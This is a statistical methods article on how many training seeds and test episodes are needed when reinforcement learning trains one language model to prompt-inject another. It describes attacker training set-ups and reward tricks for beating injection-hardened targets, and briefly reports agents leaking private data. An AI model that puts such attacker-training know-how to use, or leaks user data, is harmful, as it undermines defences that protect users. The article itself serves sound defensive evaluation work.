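# Statistical power in reinforcement learning attack experiments: how many seeds and how many episodes

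## Arms, seeds and episodes in an attack experiment

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. It determines how much data an experiment needs, and it has become a practical problem in AI security, where researchers now use reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another. The attacking model makes attempts, each attempt earns a score, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Researchers choose between the many ways to set up this training by comparing how often the trained attackers succeed. But success is often rare, and two training runs with identical settings can end with very different success rates, so a difference between two set-ups may be due to chance alone.

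Many of these attacks are prompt injections, in which an attacker plants text in an email, web page or document, and an AI system that reads it follows the planted instruction instead of the user's. Companies run such experiments on their own products. For example, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker against its browser agent and then retrained the agent on the attacks that worked. If the method used to train the attacker is weak, the defence looks stronger than it is.

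### From the first attempt to the final score

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with all the usual parts. The attacker is a language model with about 4 billion parameters, and the main target is Meta-SecAlign-8B, which its developers trained to ignore injected instructions. For each training task, the attacker receives a user's request, an accompanying document, and a goal, which is something the target should be tricked into doing. The attacker writes a passage that is inserted into the document, and the target then receives the altered document with the request and answers. A third model, the judge, reads the answer and decides whether the target followed the planted instruction. The attacker earns a reward of 1 if the target did and 0 otherwise.

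To update the attacker, the training algorithm compares the reward from each of fifteen attempts at the same task with their average, then adjusts the attacker's weights to make above-average attempts more likely. If all fifteen fail, no attempt is above average and there is almost nothing to learn from, which is a large part of why these runs are so erratic. Yin and colleagues went through 100 training tasks ten times, with fifteen attempts per task each time, for a total of 15,000 attempts on the target.

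After that the weights stay fixed and testing begins. The test set had 1,700 cases, and the attacker made ten attempts at each, for a total of 17,000. Each attempt by a finished attacker is an episode, and the share of episodes that succeed is the attack success rate, or ASR. The test estimates the finished attacker's true ASR, written p, which is the share that would succeed over an unlimited number of episodes.

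The test episodes should normally use tasks that the attacker has never trained on. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports tests on both held-out and training tasks, with eight attempts at each of 108 held-out tasks (864 episodes) and eight at each of 100 training tasks (800 episodes). The result on training tasks is useful to a defender worried about an attacker who has time to rehearse, but it mixes general skill with solutions the attacker has already found, so the two results should be reported in separate columns.

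A recipe is everything the researchers fix before training starts: the starting model, the training tasks, the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and the rule for choosing which saved version of the attacker to test. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), for instance, kept the version with the best average ASR on a separate validation set. An arm is a recipe that enters a comparison. Yin and colleagues compared four arms in attacks on Meta-SecAlign-8B: their full method (87% average ASR), two versions with one component removed (57% and 9%), and the plain algorithm (5%).

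### What a seed changes

Training uses random numbers, and a seed is the number that starts the random number generator. If researchers keep the recipe and change the seed, they get a different attacker. "A seed" has therefore also come to mean a whole run, which is one independent training of an attacker under an arm.

The random numbers affect a run in three ways. First, they set some of the initial weights. An attacker usually starts from an existing language model, so most of its weights are the same in every run, but a common training method adds pairs of small matrices to the model, and one matrix in each pair starts with random values. Second, they determine which tasks the attacker sees and in what order. Third, they affect the attacker's attempts, because a language model picks its words by sampling. This matters more in reinforcement learning than elsewhere because the attempts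 are the training data. One run can find a working attack in its first hour and learn from it, while another run with the same settings does not find one that early.

*WinDOM* (2026) is unusually exact about what the seed determines when training a model to click the right element on a screen. The seed selects 8,000 training prompts from a larger pool, sets their order, and controls the sampling of attempts. Every run starts from a byte-identical model.

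The recipe, target, judge and pool of tasks stay the same across seeds, so adding seeds can't show how the results depend on them. For example, a badly chosen learning rate affects every run, and ten seeds against one target don't show how well the recipe would work against another.

Repeating the test doesn't count as a new seed either. Attackers usually sample their words at test time too, so a second test of the same attacker gives a slightly different ASR, but it only adds episodes. *WinDOM* removed this noise by having the model always choose its most probable next word. Three repeats of one test then all gave 278 correct out of 510, so any remaining spread between runs had to come from training.

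In *WinDOM*, the best and worst of three seeds differed by at most 0.9 percentage points. The spread was much larger in Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* taught a model to reason in Greek by imitation of examples, without reinforcement learning, and trained one configuration three times with only the seed changed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The spread therefore depends on the task and the method, and a research team can't use a figure from someone else's experiment with much confidence.

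### One attacker, or the recipe behind it

A measured ASR can be used to evaluate either a single attacker or the training recipe that produced it. A security team with a finished attacker wants to know how often that attacker breaks its product. A researcher who claims that a new reward produces stronger attackers needs to know about all the attackers that the recipe could have produced.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the distinction by comparing a trained agent to a laboratory rat and the fully specified algorithm to the rat's subspecies. One rat's run through a maze is evidence about that rat. To learn about the subspecies, a researcher has to test many rats, because individuals differ in genes and upbringing.

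Each episode is another sample of a single trained attacker's performance, so running enough of them can estimate that attacker's true success rate to any desired precision. However many episodes are run, they contain no information about what a second training run would have produced, because they all test the same attacker. Only training with more seeds provides that information.

Suppose two arms use the same recipe, and a team trains one attacker in each. By chance, the first attacker has a true ASR of 2% and the second 9%. The team runs 100,000 episodes on each, which estimates both rates to within about 0.2 percentage points. A test that treats every episode as independent evidence about the recipe will then find a highly significant difference. The two attackers do differ, but their recipes are identical, and running more episodes would only make the team more confident in the wrong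 conclusion.

This mistake is called pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a network simulation that sends a million packets in one run, which produces a million observations of a single experimental unit. He recommends reducing each independent run to one number and comparing those numbers. In an attack experiment, an arm with S seeds therefore contributes S success rates, regardless of the number of episodes n each rate is averaged over.

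In 2021, *The MultiBERTs* made the same separation for language-model pretraining, proposing a way to account jointly for the randomness of seeds and the limited size of the test set. Recent measurements suggest that the neglected part, variation between training runs, can be the larger one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the uncertainty from their choice of 1,000 test questions at about 3.4 points either way, and found that the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. Closer to the present subject, *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) reports a search for prompt injections in which outcomes varied eightfold between seeds, more than they varied between the two versions of the search algorithm being compared. That search didn't train an attacker model, so the figure shows how much the results of searching for attacks can vary but doesn't carry over to trained attackers.

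A comparison with few seeds can still be informative when the gap is large. Among the four arms of *PISmith*, ordinary luck with seeds can't explain the difference between 5% and 87%. About the only way for seeds to produce such a gap is for a run to fail outright, which does happen. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports that some runs collapsed into very poor attackers after the researchers added a reward for variety. For the smaller gap between 5% and 9%, the 17,000 episodes behind each figure measure the trained attackers well, but they don't show whether the two arms would keep the same order after retraining.

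### Being wrong in either direction

An experiment that compares two arms can produce a false positive, which means finding a difference when none exists. The false positive rate is the probability of this error when the arms are equal, and researchers usually set it at 5%. The chance of at least one false positive rises with the number of comparisons. A team that makes ten independent comparisons of equal arms has about a 40% chance of getting one or more.

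*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) deliberately produced a false positive to show how convincing one can look. It compared two algorithms that performed equally well on a simulated running task, using five seeds for each. The learning curves were separated, and a standard test gave a p-value of 0.031, meaning that equal algorithms would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. A second test also found a difference. The problem persists, and in 2026 Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that varying the seed invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

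An experiment can also miss a real difference between arms, and power is the probability that it won't. At 80% power, a common target, one experiment in five still misses the difference. At 30% power, seven in ten miss it, so finding "no significant difference" is little evidence that the arms perform equally.

Power always refers to a difference of a particular size. Hardly any experiment could detect an improvement from 5% to 5.1%, and few people would care about one. So before the first run, researchers have to choose the smallest difference worth detecting. This is a judgement about what would change a decision, such as whether anyone would switch recipes for two extra points of ASR, or for five. It can't be made by statistics alone, and everything else depends on it. For a given experiment, a stricter threshold for declaring a difference lowers both the false positive rate and the power.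 Combining a low false positive rate with high power takes more data, which for a claim about recipes mainly means more seeds.

### A running example

Suppose arm A has a true attack success rate (ASR) of 5% and arm B has one of 10%, each averaged over all the attackers its recipe could produce. Individual attackers' true ASRs vary around their arm's average with a between-seed standard deviation, τ, of 5 percentage points. τ excludes the error from testing each attacker on a limited number of episodes. The smallest difference worth detecting is the true difference of 5 percentage points, and the false positive rate is the customary 5%.

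The two averages are realistic, since they are close to those of the weakest pair of arms in *PISmith*. The spread of five points is more of a guess. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), each method searched for prompt injections three times on each of four target models, and the standard deviation of the ASR ranged from 0.7 to 5.8 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a standard deviation of 4.4 points on their Greek benchmark, but from only three runs, so its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7. Neither study trained attackers by reinforcement learning. Five points is towards the high end of what they measured, which seems sensible for reinforcement learning because some runs collapse.

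The true ASRs of arm A's attackers can't follow a bell curve, because one with an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 5 points would put about one attacker in six below zero. The distribution must be skewed, with many attackers that hardly ever succeed and a few that do much better than 5%. Under a beta distribution, a plausible shape that keeps every rate between 0 and 100%, about a fifth of arm A's attackers have a true ASR under 1%.

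With numbers like these, training one attacker per arm is a poor way to find out which recipe is better. Two attackers from the same arm differ by 5 to 6 points on average, which is at least as large as the difference between the arms. Even if a team measures one attacker from each arm without error, the attacker from the worse arm scores higher between a fifth and a quarter of the time.

The team can train more attackers or test each one on more episodes, and both cost money. At the scale of *PISmith*, each additional seed requires another 15,000 training attempts on the target before testing begins. How many seeds per arm and episodes per seed does the team need to tell 5% from 10% reliably?

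## How many episodes are needed to measure one trained attacker

Choosing the number of episodes is easier than choosing the number of seeds. Testing a trained attacker is like flipping a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability p, where each episode is one flip. An attacker trained from another seed has its own p, but a team first has to estimate p for the attacker it has and find out whether that attacker beats another one. The calculations below assume that the judge scores every episode correctly.

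### The error around a measured rate

Suppose an attacker succeeds x times in n episodes. The estimate of its true ASR is p̂ = x/n. If the episodes are independent, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an attacker with a true ASR of 5%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points after 100 episodes, 0.7 after 1,000 and 0.2 after 10,000. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so cutting it to a tenth requires a hundred times as many episodes.

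Researchers usually report this error as a 95% confidence interval. If the test were run many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate. The simplest version is p̂ ± 1.96 × SE, where the SE is calculated with p̂ in place of the unknown p. By this formula, measuring an ASR of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 episodes, and measuring it to within half a point takes about 7,300.

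The simple interval assumes the estimate follows a bell curve around the true success rate, a poor assumption when successes are rare. The table compares this interval with two better ones for an attacker tested on 100 episodes.

| Successes in 100 | Simple normal interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
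| 5 | 0.7% to 9.3% | 2.2% to 11.2% | 1.6% to 11.3% |

With no successes, the simple interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that 100 failures prove the attacker can never succeed. With one success, it includes impossible negative rates. With five, it sits too low, although it looks reasonable. Both better intervals then extend further above 5% than below it, and both include 10%. So an attacker that scores 5 out of 100 could easily be a typical attacker from either arm of the running example.

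Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often the simple interval fails. They simulated 80,000 small test sets with known true rates and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the interval does worse near the edges of that range. For an attacker with a true ASR of 1%, 100 episodes produce no successes 37% of the time, and the interval then misses the true rate. Overall, it contains the true rate only about 63% of the time at a true ASR of 1%, and about 88% of the time at 5%.

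The Wilson interval fixes most of this with a small change. The simple interval uses the standard error that would apply if the estimate were exactly right. Wilson's method goes through every possible true rate p, works out the standard error that this p would imply, and keeps p if the observed p̂ lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the endpoints gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

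With no successes, this becomes a range from 0 to z²/(n + z²), which is 3.7% for 100 episodes.

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities directly, without a bell-curve approximation. Its upper end is the success rate at which x or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which x or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. It contains the true rate p at least 95% of the time whatever p is, and usually more often, so it is wider than it needs to be. At a true ASR of 1% and 100 episodes, the exact interval contains the true rate 98% of the time and the Wilson interval 92%.

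Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that initially assumes all rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely. That assumption is odd for attacks that almost never work. For example, after ten failures in ten episodes, the Bayesian estimate of the ASR is still 8.3%. With hundreds of episodes, the choice hardly matters. The Wilson interval is a good default for routine reporting, but the exact interval better supports a claim that an attack very rarely succeeds, because its guarantee also holds near zero.

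### When no attempt succeeds

Weak attackers often finish a test without a single success, and there is a simple rule for what this implies. If the true ASR is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. An attacker that fails all 100 episodes could therefore have a true ASR of about 3%, and one that fails all 1,000 could have a true ASR of about 0.3%. The table gives 3.6% for the same 100 failures because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which changes the 3 in 3/n to 3.7.

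Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety benchmarks, where a success is a harmful answer from the model under test. Zero harmful answers to 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers, and zero in 2,100 gives 0.14%. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of giving none in 520. If the rate is one in a hundred, 299 prompts bring the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5%. A test with no harmful answers can therefore provide almost no evidence against a rare failure, even when it is strong evidence against a common one.

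### Telling two attackers apart

Comparing two attackers takes many more episodes than putting a ceiling on one, because both measurements have errors and the difference may be small. With n episodes on each, the standard error of the difference is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting the gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

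n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding.

| True ASRs | Episodes per attacker | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | about 435 | 22 and 44 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.5% and 1% | about 4,670 | 23 and 47 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 | 24 and 47 |

(The formula as printed gives 432 for the top row. A common refinement, which calculates the test's threshold from the average of the two rates, gives 435.)

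Halving both success rates roughly doubles the number of episodes needed. When p is small, p(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so halving the rates roughly halves the numerator. It also halves the gap between the rates, which reduces the squared gap in the denominator to a quarter. As the last column shows, an experiment can reliably detect a doubling of the success rate once the weaker attacker has succeeded about 23 times and the stronger one about 46 times, and rarer successes take more episodes to collect.

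Smaller improvements take far more episodes to detect. Telling 5% from 6% takes about 8,200 episodes per attacker, nineteen times as many as telling 5% from 10%. With only 100 episodes per attacker, a test comparing attackers at 5% and 10% has a power of about 27%.

The choice of test also changes the count slightly. Fisher's exact test, which is popular for small samples, is conservative. Its real false positive rate is below the stated 5%, which reduces its power. By a standard approximation, separating 5% from 10% with Fisher's test takes about 475 episodes per attacker instead of 435. The ordinary z-test, on which the formula is based, can produce too many false positives. Baas, Racah and colleagues (2026), in *An Integer Programming-Based Approach to Construct Exact Two-Sample Binomial Tests*, searched by computer for the one-sided test with the highest average power among those that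 never exceed the stated false positive rate. They report gains in power of up to 35% over Fisher's test. The search is practical for up to about 300 total observations, fewer than any row of the table requires. For larger samples they suggest the mid-p version of Fisher's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. It doesn't strictly guarantee the 5% limit, but it was the best of the non-exact tests they tried.

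### An audit of eight safety benchmarks

Published benchmarks are often much smaller than these numbers require. Kaur estimated the power of eight safety test suites to detect a drop in harm rate from 1% in an old model to 0.5% in a new one. For each suite, Kaur simulated 8,000 pairs of results, drawing each model's number of harmful answers from a binomial distribution, and applied a one-sided test at the 5% level. AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, had a power of 22.6%, and HarmBench, with 400 requests, had 18.7%. The largest suite, with 2,100 items, reached only 59.3%. Reaching 80% would take 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided one.

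The AdvBench figure is easy to check. With 520 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is √((0.0099 + 0.004975)/520), or 0.53 percentage points. The true difference of 0.5 points is therefore 0.93 standard errors, while a one-sided test needs 1.645. To reach significance, the observed difference must exceed the true one by at least 0.71 standard errors, which happens about 24% of the time. This is slightly above Kaur's 22.6%, probably because the normal approximation is poor when the expected counts are only about five harmful answers for one model and between two and three for the other. A two-sided test would have only about 15% power.

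Kaur assumed the harm rates rather than running models on these benchmarks, and used the same rates for all eight suites, so the suites differ only in their number of items. One suite tests whether models refuse harmless requests and another consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither measures harmful answers. The audit therefore shows what tests of these sizes can detect at a given rate, not which benchmarks are better. The result also depends heavily on the assumed rate. If harmful answers occur 8% of the time and the new model halves that, half of the suites have enough power.

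The calculation also treats the prompts as roughly independent. Kaur points out that real benchmarks contain families of prompts written from the same template, and a model that falls for one prompt in a family is more likely to fall for the others. This makes the real power lower than the calculated power, perhaps by a lot. The problem is worse in attack experiments because they often make several attempts at exactly the same task.

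### When several attempts share a task

Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks and succeeds 50 times in total, for an ASR of 5%. At one extreme, every task has the same 5% chance of success on each attempt. The test then contains 1,000 independent observations, and the standard error is 0.7 percentage points. At the other extreme, the same 5% ASR comes from five tasks that always work and 95 that never do. The nine extra attempts at each task then add no information, so the test contains only 100 independent observations, and the standard error is 2.2 points.

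*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) derives the general formula. The paper examines whether harmless rewrites of the surrounding code make AI bug-fixing agents fail. The researchers had to choose between running the agent several times on each rewritten version and running it once on each of many versions. An attack test involves the same choice, with tasks in place of versions.

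Let M be the number of tasks, drawn at random from a large pool, and K the number of attempts at each, so that n = MK. Each task has its own success probability for this attacker. Let σ² be the variance of these probabilities across tasks, and ν the average variance of a single attempt around its own task's probability. The measured rate on one task differs from the overall ASR for two reasons: the task may be easier or harder than average, which contributes σ², and K attempts measure the task imprecisely, which contributes ν/K. Averaging over M independent tasks divides the sum by M:

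variance of p̂ = (σ² + ν/K)/M = (Kσ² + ν)/n

For a fixed total of n attempts, the variance rises with K whenever tasks differ, so the best choice is K = 1, with every attempt made on a new task. An attempt at a new task samples both kinds of variation, while a repeat attempt samples only one. Because σ² + ν = p(1 − p), the formula for K = 1 is the binomial one, and every sample size in the table above holds for a test that attempts each task once.

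The formula can also be written as a correction to the binomial variance:

variance of p̂ = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (K − 1)ρ_task]

Here ρ_task = σ²/(p(1 − p)) is the intraclass correlation for tasks, the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 when all tasks are equally hard and 1 when the attack either always succeeds or always fails on each task. Dividing n by the design effect, the factor in square brackets, gives the number of independent episodes that would be equally informative.

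*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured this correlation by running AI agents on the same questions up to 64 times. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests the ability to combine facts from several documents. Neither benchmark involves attacks, so the numbers are only a rough guide. The lowest correlation came from an agent that answered only 6.6% of GAIA's hardest questions correctly. That agent is probably the closest match to a weak attacker. With ten attempts per task, even a correlation of 0.30 gives a design effect of 3.7, so separating 5% from 10% would take about 1,600 episodes per attacker instead of 435.

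Besides the formula with two variances, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error that treats every attempt at every question as independent. If the result is supposed to hold for questions beyond those tested, this second standard error can be much too small. For a test like theirs on FRAMES, with 50 questions and 64 attempts at each, a correlation of 0.6 between attempts at the same question makes the true standard error about six times larger.

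*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) compares two ways of calculating confidence intervals for language models playing strategic games. Repeated trials under one condition shared the same prompt, game and history of play. The study first calculated Wilson intervals, which treat the trials as independent. It then used a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole groups of related trials at random with replacement and recalculates the result, in this case 2,000 times. The bootstrap intervals for individual models were wider by a median factor of 4.1. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, about 17 trials carried as much information as one independent trial.

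If every task gets the same number of attempts, the team can get a valid standard error more easily by calculating one success rate per task, taking the standard deviation of those rates, and dividing it by √M. This works well with many tasks but badly with few. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals that corrected for groups of related questions still contained the true value too rarely when data were scarce. Only a Bayesian model of the groups did well at every sample size they tried.

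Clustering also weakens the zero-count rule. If an attacker fails on all ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, 3/n gives an upper bound of 0.3%. But if attempts at the same task nearly always end the same way, the 1,000 attempts are worth only about 100 independent ones, and the bound is about 3%. It is impossible to tell from the data which bound is right, because 1,000 identical outcomes contain no information about the correlation. Bootstrapping doesn't help either, since resampling only failures gives an interval of zero width. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks instead of the number of attempts is safe however correlated the attempts are.

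A report also has to make clear what its rate counts. Kaur cites the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The developers sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but reported only the number of prompts, so readers can't work out the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users. Kaur's preliminary review of nine such documents found none that reported how strongly repeated responses to a prompt resemble each other. Episodes can also be miscounted when an attacker adapts. If it sends a hundred messages and bases each one on the last reply, the whole exchange is one episode, and counting it as a hundred makes the test look far larger than it is.

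### New tasks or more attempts

The advice to prefer new tasks holds up across different assumptions about how much tasks differ. Mustahsan and colleagues find that, with 400 attempts in total, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with forty each. Their example assumes a correlation of 0.83, which means tasks differ more than in any of their measurements. At a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is still 65%.

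New tasks add less information, however, if they are variants of existing ones. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether AI agents that operate a user's apps reveal private information to the wrong people. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked information in 13.7% of the 117 scenarios, with an already wide 95% interval of 7.7% to 20.5%. A search program generated those scenarios from 28 handwritten starting points. If scenarios with the same starting point tend to produce the same outcome, an interval that treats all 117 as independent is too narrow. Twenty paraphrases of one planted instruction in an attack test are likewise closer to one task than to twenty.

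Repeats are still necessary in some cases, such as when the tasks run out. Good attack tasks take work to write, and many test sets have only about a hundred. The evaluation in *Activation Consistency Training* used 864 held-out episodes, eight on each of 108 tasks. With a true ASR of 5% and a within-task correlation of 0.3, these would be equivalent to about 280 independent episodes, with a standard error of 1.3 points. Further attempts on the same tasks help less and less. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 360 independent episodes, short of the 435 needed to separate 5% from 10%. To reach that precision, the team has to write more tasks, or run both attackers on the same tasks and compare the results task by task.

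This limit applies to claims about tasks in general. If a team only wants to know how an attacker performs on those 108 tasks, differences between tasks no longer add error, because the test includes every task of interest. Only ν remains, and the standard error of the same 864 episodes falls to 0.6 points. Mahmud and colleagues take this approach with their 54 software bugs and state that their intervals don't cover the choice of bugs. The smaller error is legitimate for claims about the tested tasks, but a team that reports it and then writes about prompt injection in general is claiming more precision than it has.

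With a fixed list of tasks, repeating a few of them can also show how far to trust the result. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, when the evaluator can't do all 4,400 runs. If all five runs of each task would agree, one run per task gives the exact score. But the evaluator can't know this from single runs, so an interval that is valid in every case has to be wide. The paper's solution is to run every task once, run a random 220 of them a second time, and count how often the two results differ. Few disagreements justify a narrower interval. On recorded results from a coding benchmark, the intervals were narrower on average than those from picking 1,100 of the 4,400 runs at random. This held for 15 of 16 model configurations, and the median reduction was 30.6%. The guarantee covers only the planned runs on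 the listed tasks, so it doesn't support claims about new tasks.

Repeats are also necessary when the question is about individual tasks, such as which planted instructions a product is most vulnerable to, or how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. These questions take many runs to answer. Mahmud and colleagues ran their agents 20 times per bug on the original code and 20 times on rewritten code, and found that they could detect only changes of about 25 percentage points or more for a single bug. Of 432 comparisons, 14 had an interval that excluded zero, which is no more than a 5% false positive rate could produce by chance. Their averages over all the bugs were far more precise, and six of the sixteen showed a clear effect. Attack experiments likewise need many attempts per task. Distinguishing an attacker that succeeds 5% of the time from one that succeeds 10% of the time on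 a single task takes about 435 attempts by each.

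## Why sparse rewards make training runs differ

Two training runs with the same setup sometimes produce attackers of very different strength. Running more test episodes measures each finished attacker more precisely but doesn't explain the difference. In attack experiments, much of it arises because early attempts rarely succeed. The training algorithm learns by comparing successes with failures, so it has nothing to compare until an attempt succeeds. Luck largely determines when that first success comes, or whether it comes at all.

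### What one group of attempts teaches

Researchers usually train these attackers with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm from 2024, or a variant of it. As in the *PISmith* experiment, the attacker makes a group of G attempts at the same training task, and each attempt earns a reward r of 1 or 0. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage:

A = (r − r̄)/(σ + ε)

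Here r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, with a stronger effect for advantages farther from zero.

Suppose G is 16. If eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is +3.9 and each failure has −0.26, so a rare success strongly influences the weights. If all sixteen fail or all sixteen succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero.

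Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability s, all G attempts fail with probability (1 − s)^G and all succeed with probability s^G, so

P(informative) = 1 − (1 − s)^G − s^G

When each group has G = 16 attempts, the chance that a group contains at least one success is 1.6% if the success rate s is 0.1%, 14.9% if s is 1%, and 81.5% if s is 10%. An attacker that succeeds once in a thousand attempts therefore learns nothing from about 98% of its groups.

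Larger groups don't solve this problem if the total number of attempts is fixed. When successes are rare, nearly every informative group contains exactly one success, so a run has about as many informative groups as successes, whatever the group size.

The formula applies to a single task, and *Climbing the Hill* averages it over all the training tasks. The averaging matters because successes tend to concentrate on easy tasks. With an average success rate of 1%, 14.9% of groups are informative if all tasks are equally hard. If instead a tenth of the tasks have a 10% success rate and the rest have none, 8.1% of groups are informative. If every attempt succeeds on one task in a hundred and every attempt fails on the others, no group is informative.

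The signal can also disappear because a model becomes too sure of its answers. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on survey opinions in several stages. Models whose last stage was GRPO exaggerated the imbalances in their training data the least. The researchers suggest this may be because rewards differ less when most of a model's sampled answers are the same, which leaves GRPO less to learn from.

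An attacker can get stuck even after its first few successes. *PISmith* describes how plain GRPO overfits to the few injections that happen to work. The attacker's attempts become more alike, so it stops exploring before it finds an attack that works broadly. Against the defended model Meta-SecAlign-8B, the average reward under plain GRPO stayed near zero throughout training.

While rewards are low, the *PISmith* method adds a bonus for varied word choices and multiplies the advantage of each success by up to about five. Neither change helps if no attempt succeeds. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) instead gives failed attempts different scores, using a second model to judge which of two injections is more likely to work.

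### Waiting for the first success

Suppose an untrained attacker succeeds once in 100,000 attempts on average, and a training run makes 100,000 attempts. The expected number of successes is one, but many runs won't get any. The probability that N attempts all fail is

(1 − s)^N ≈ e^(−Ns)

With Ns = 1, this is e^(−1), or 37%. So more than a third of runs never have a success, even though they use the same recipe as the runs that do.

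The share of runs without a success is very sensitive to the starting success rate, s. If s doubles to 2 in 100,000, the share falls from 37% to 14%, and if s halves instead, it rises to 61%. One recipe can therefore look much better than another because its starting model or instructions are slightly better, even if its learning algorithm is no better. At the original rate, a team needs about 300,000 attempts per run to reduce the share to 5%, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule for tests without a success.

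Runs that succeed at least once have their first success at very different times. About one run in ten has its first success within the first 10,000 attempts and has at least 90,000 left to learn from it, while about one in 25 has its first success in the last 10,000 attempts and has almost no time to learn from it. Even if every run improved at the same speed after its first success, their final success rates would differ because the training budget is fixed.

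Real attack experiments often have much smaller training budgets than this. A *PISmith* run makes 15,000 attempts, so a starting success rate of 1 in 15,000 gives the same 37% chance of no success.

The calculation assumes that s stays constant until the first success. This is nearly true for plain GRPO. While every attempt fails, all advantages are zero, and so is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the attacker hasn't moved. The bonus for variety in *PISmith* breaks the assumption, because it changes the weights even when all rewards are zero. It may raise s by making the attempts more diverse, but it can also lower s, because too much randomness turns the injections into nonsense. The method therefore switches the bonus off once the attempts are varied enough. If s changes, Ns in the formula is replaced by the sum of the success chances over all attempts.

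A first success also doesn't guarantee that a run will take off, meaning that it begins to succeed regularly. One success changes the weights a little, and the attacker may then fail thousands more times. With a constant s of 1 in 100,000, at most 63% of runs could take off, because only that share get a success.

### A simple model of take-off

The simplest description of such a recipe has only two outcomes. A run takes off with probability q and ends with a true ASR of a, and otherwise it ends near zero. The average ASR over all runs is then aq. The variance is the average of the squared rates minus the square of the average rate. The squared rates average a²q, because a share q of the runs contributes a² and the rest contribute nothing. So

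τ² = a²q − (aq)² = a²q(1 − q)

A recipe with q = 0.3 and a = 0.6 has an average ASR of 18% and a between-seed standard deviation of 0.6 × √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 27 percentage points. The standard deviation is larger than the average, and no single run ends near 18%.

The attackers that take off won't all reach exactly 60%. If their true rates vary with a standard deviation of ω, the variance between runs, τ², grows by qω². With an ω of ten points, τ rises only from 27.5 to 28.0 points, so most of the spread comes from whether runs take off.

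The ratio of τ to the average is √((1 − q)/q), which doesn't depend on how strong the successful attackers are. τ is a third of the average when 90% of runs take off, equal to it when half do, and three times as large when only 10% do. The running example fits this model if half the runs in arm A reach 10%, four in five runs in arm B reach 12.5%, and the rest stay at zero. The averages are then 5% for arm A and 10% for arm B, with a τ of 5 points in both.

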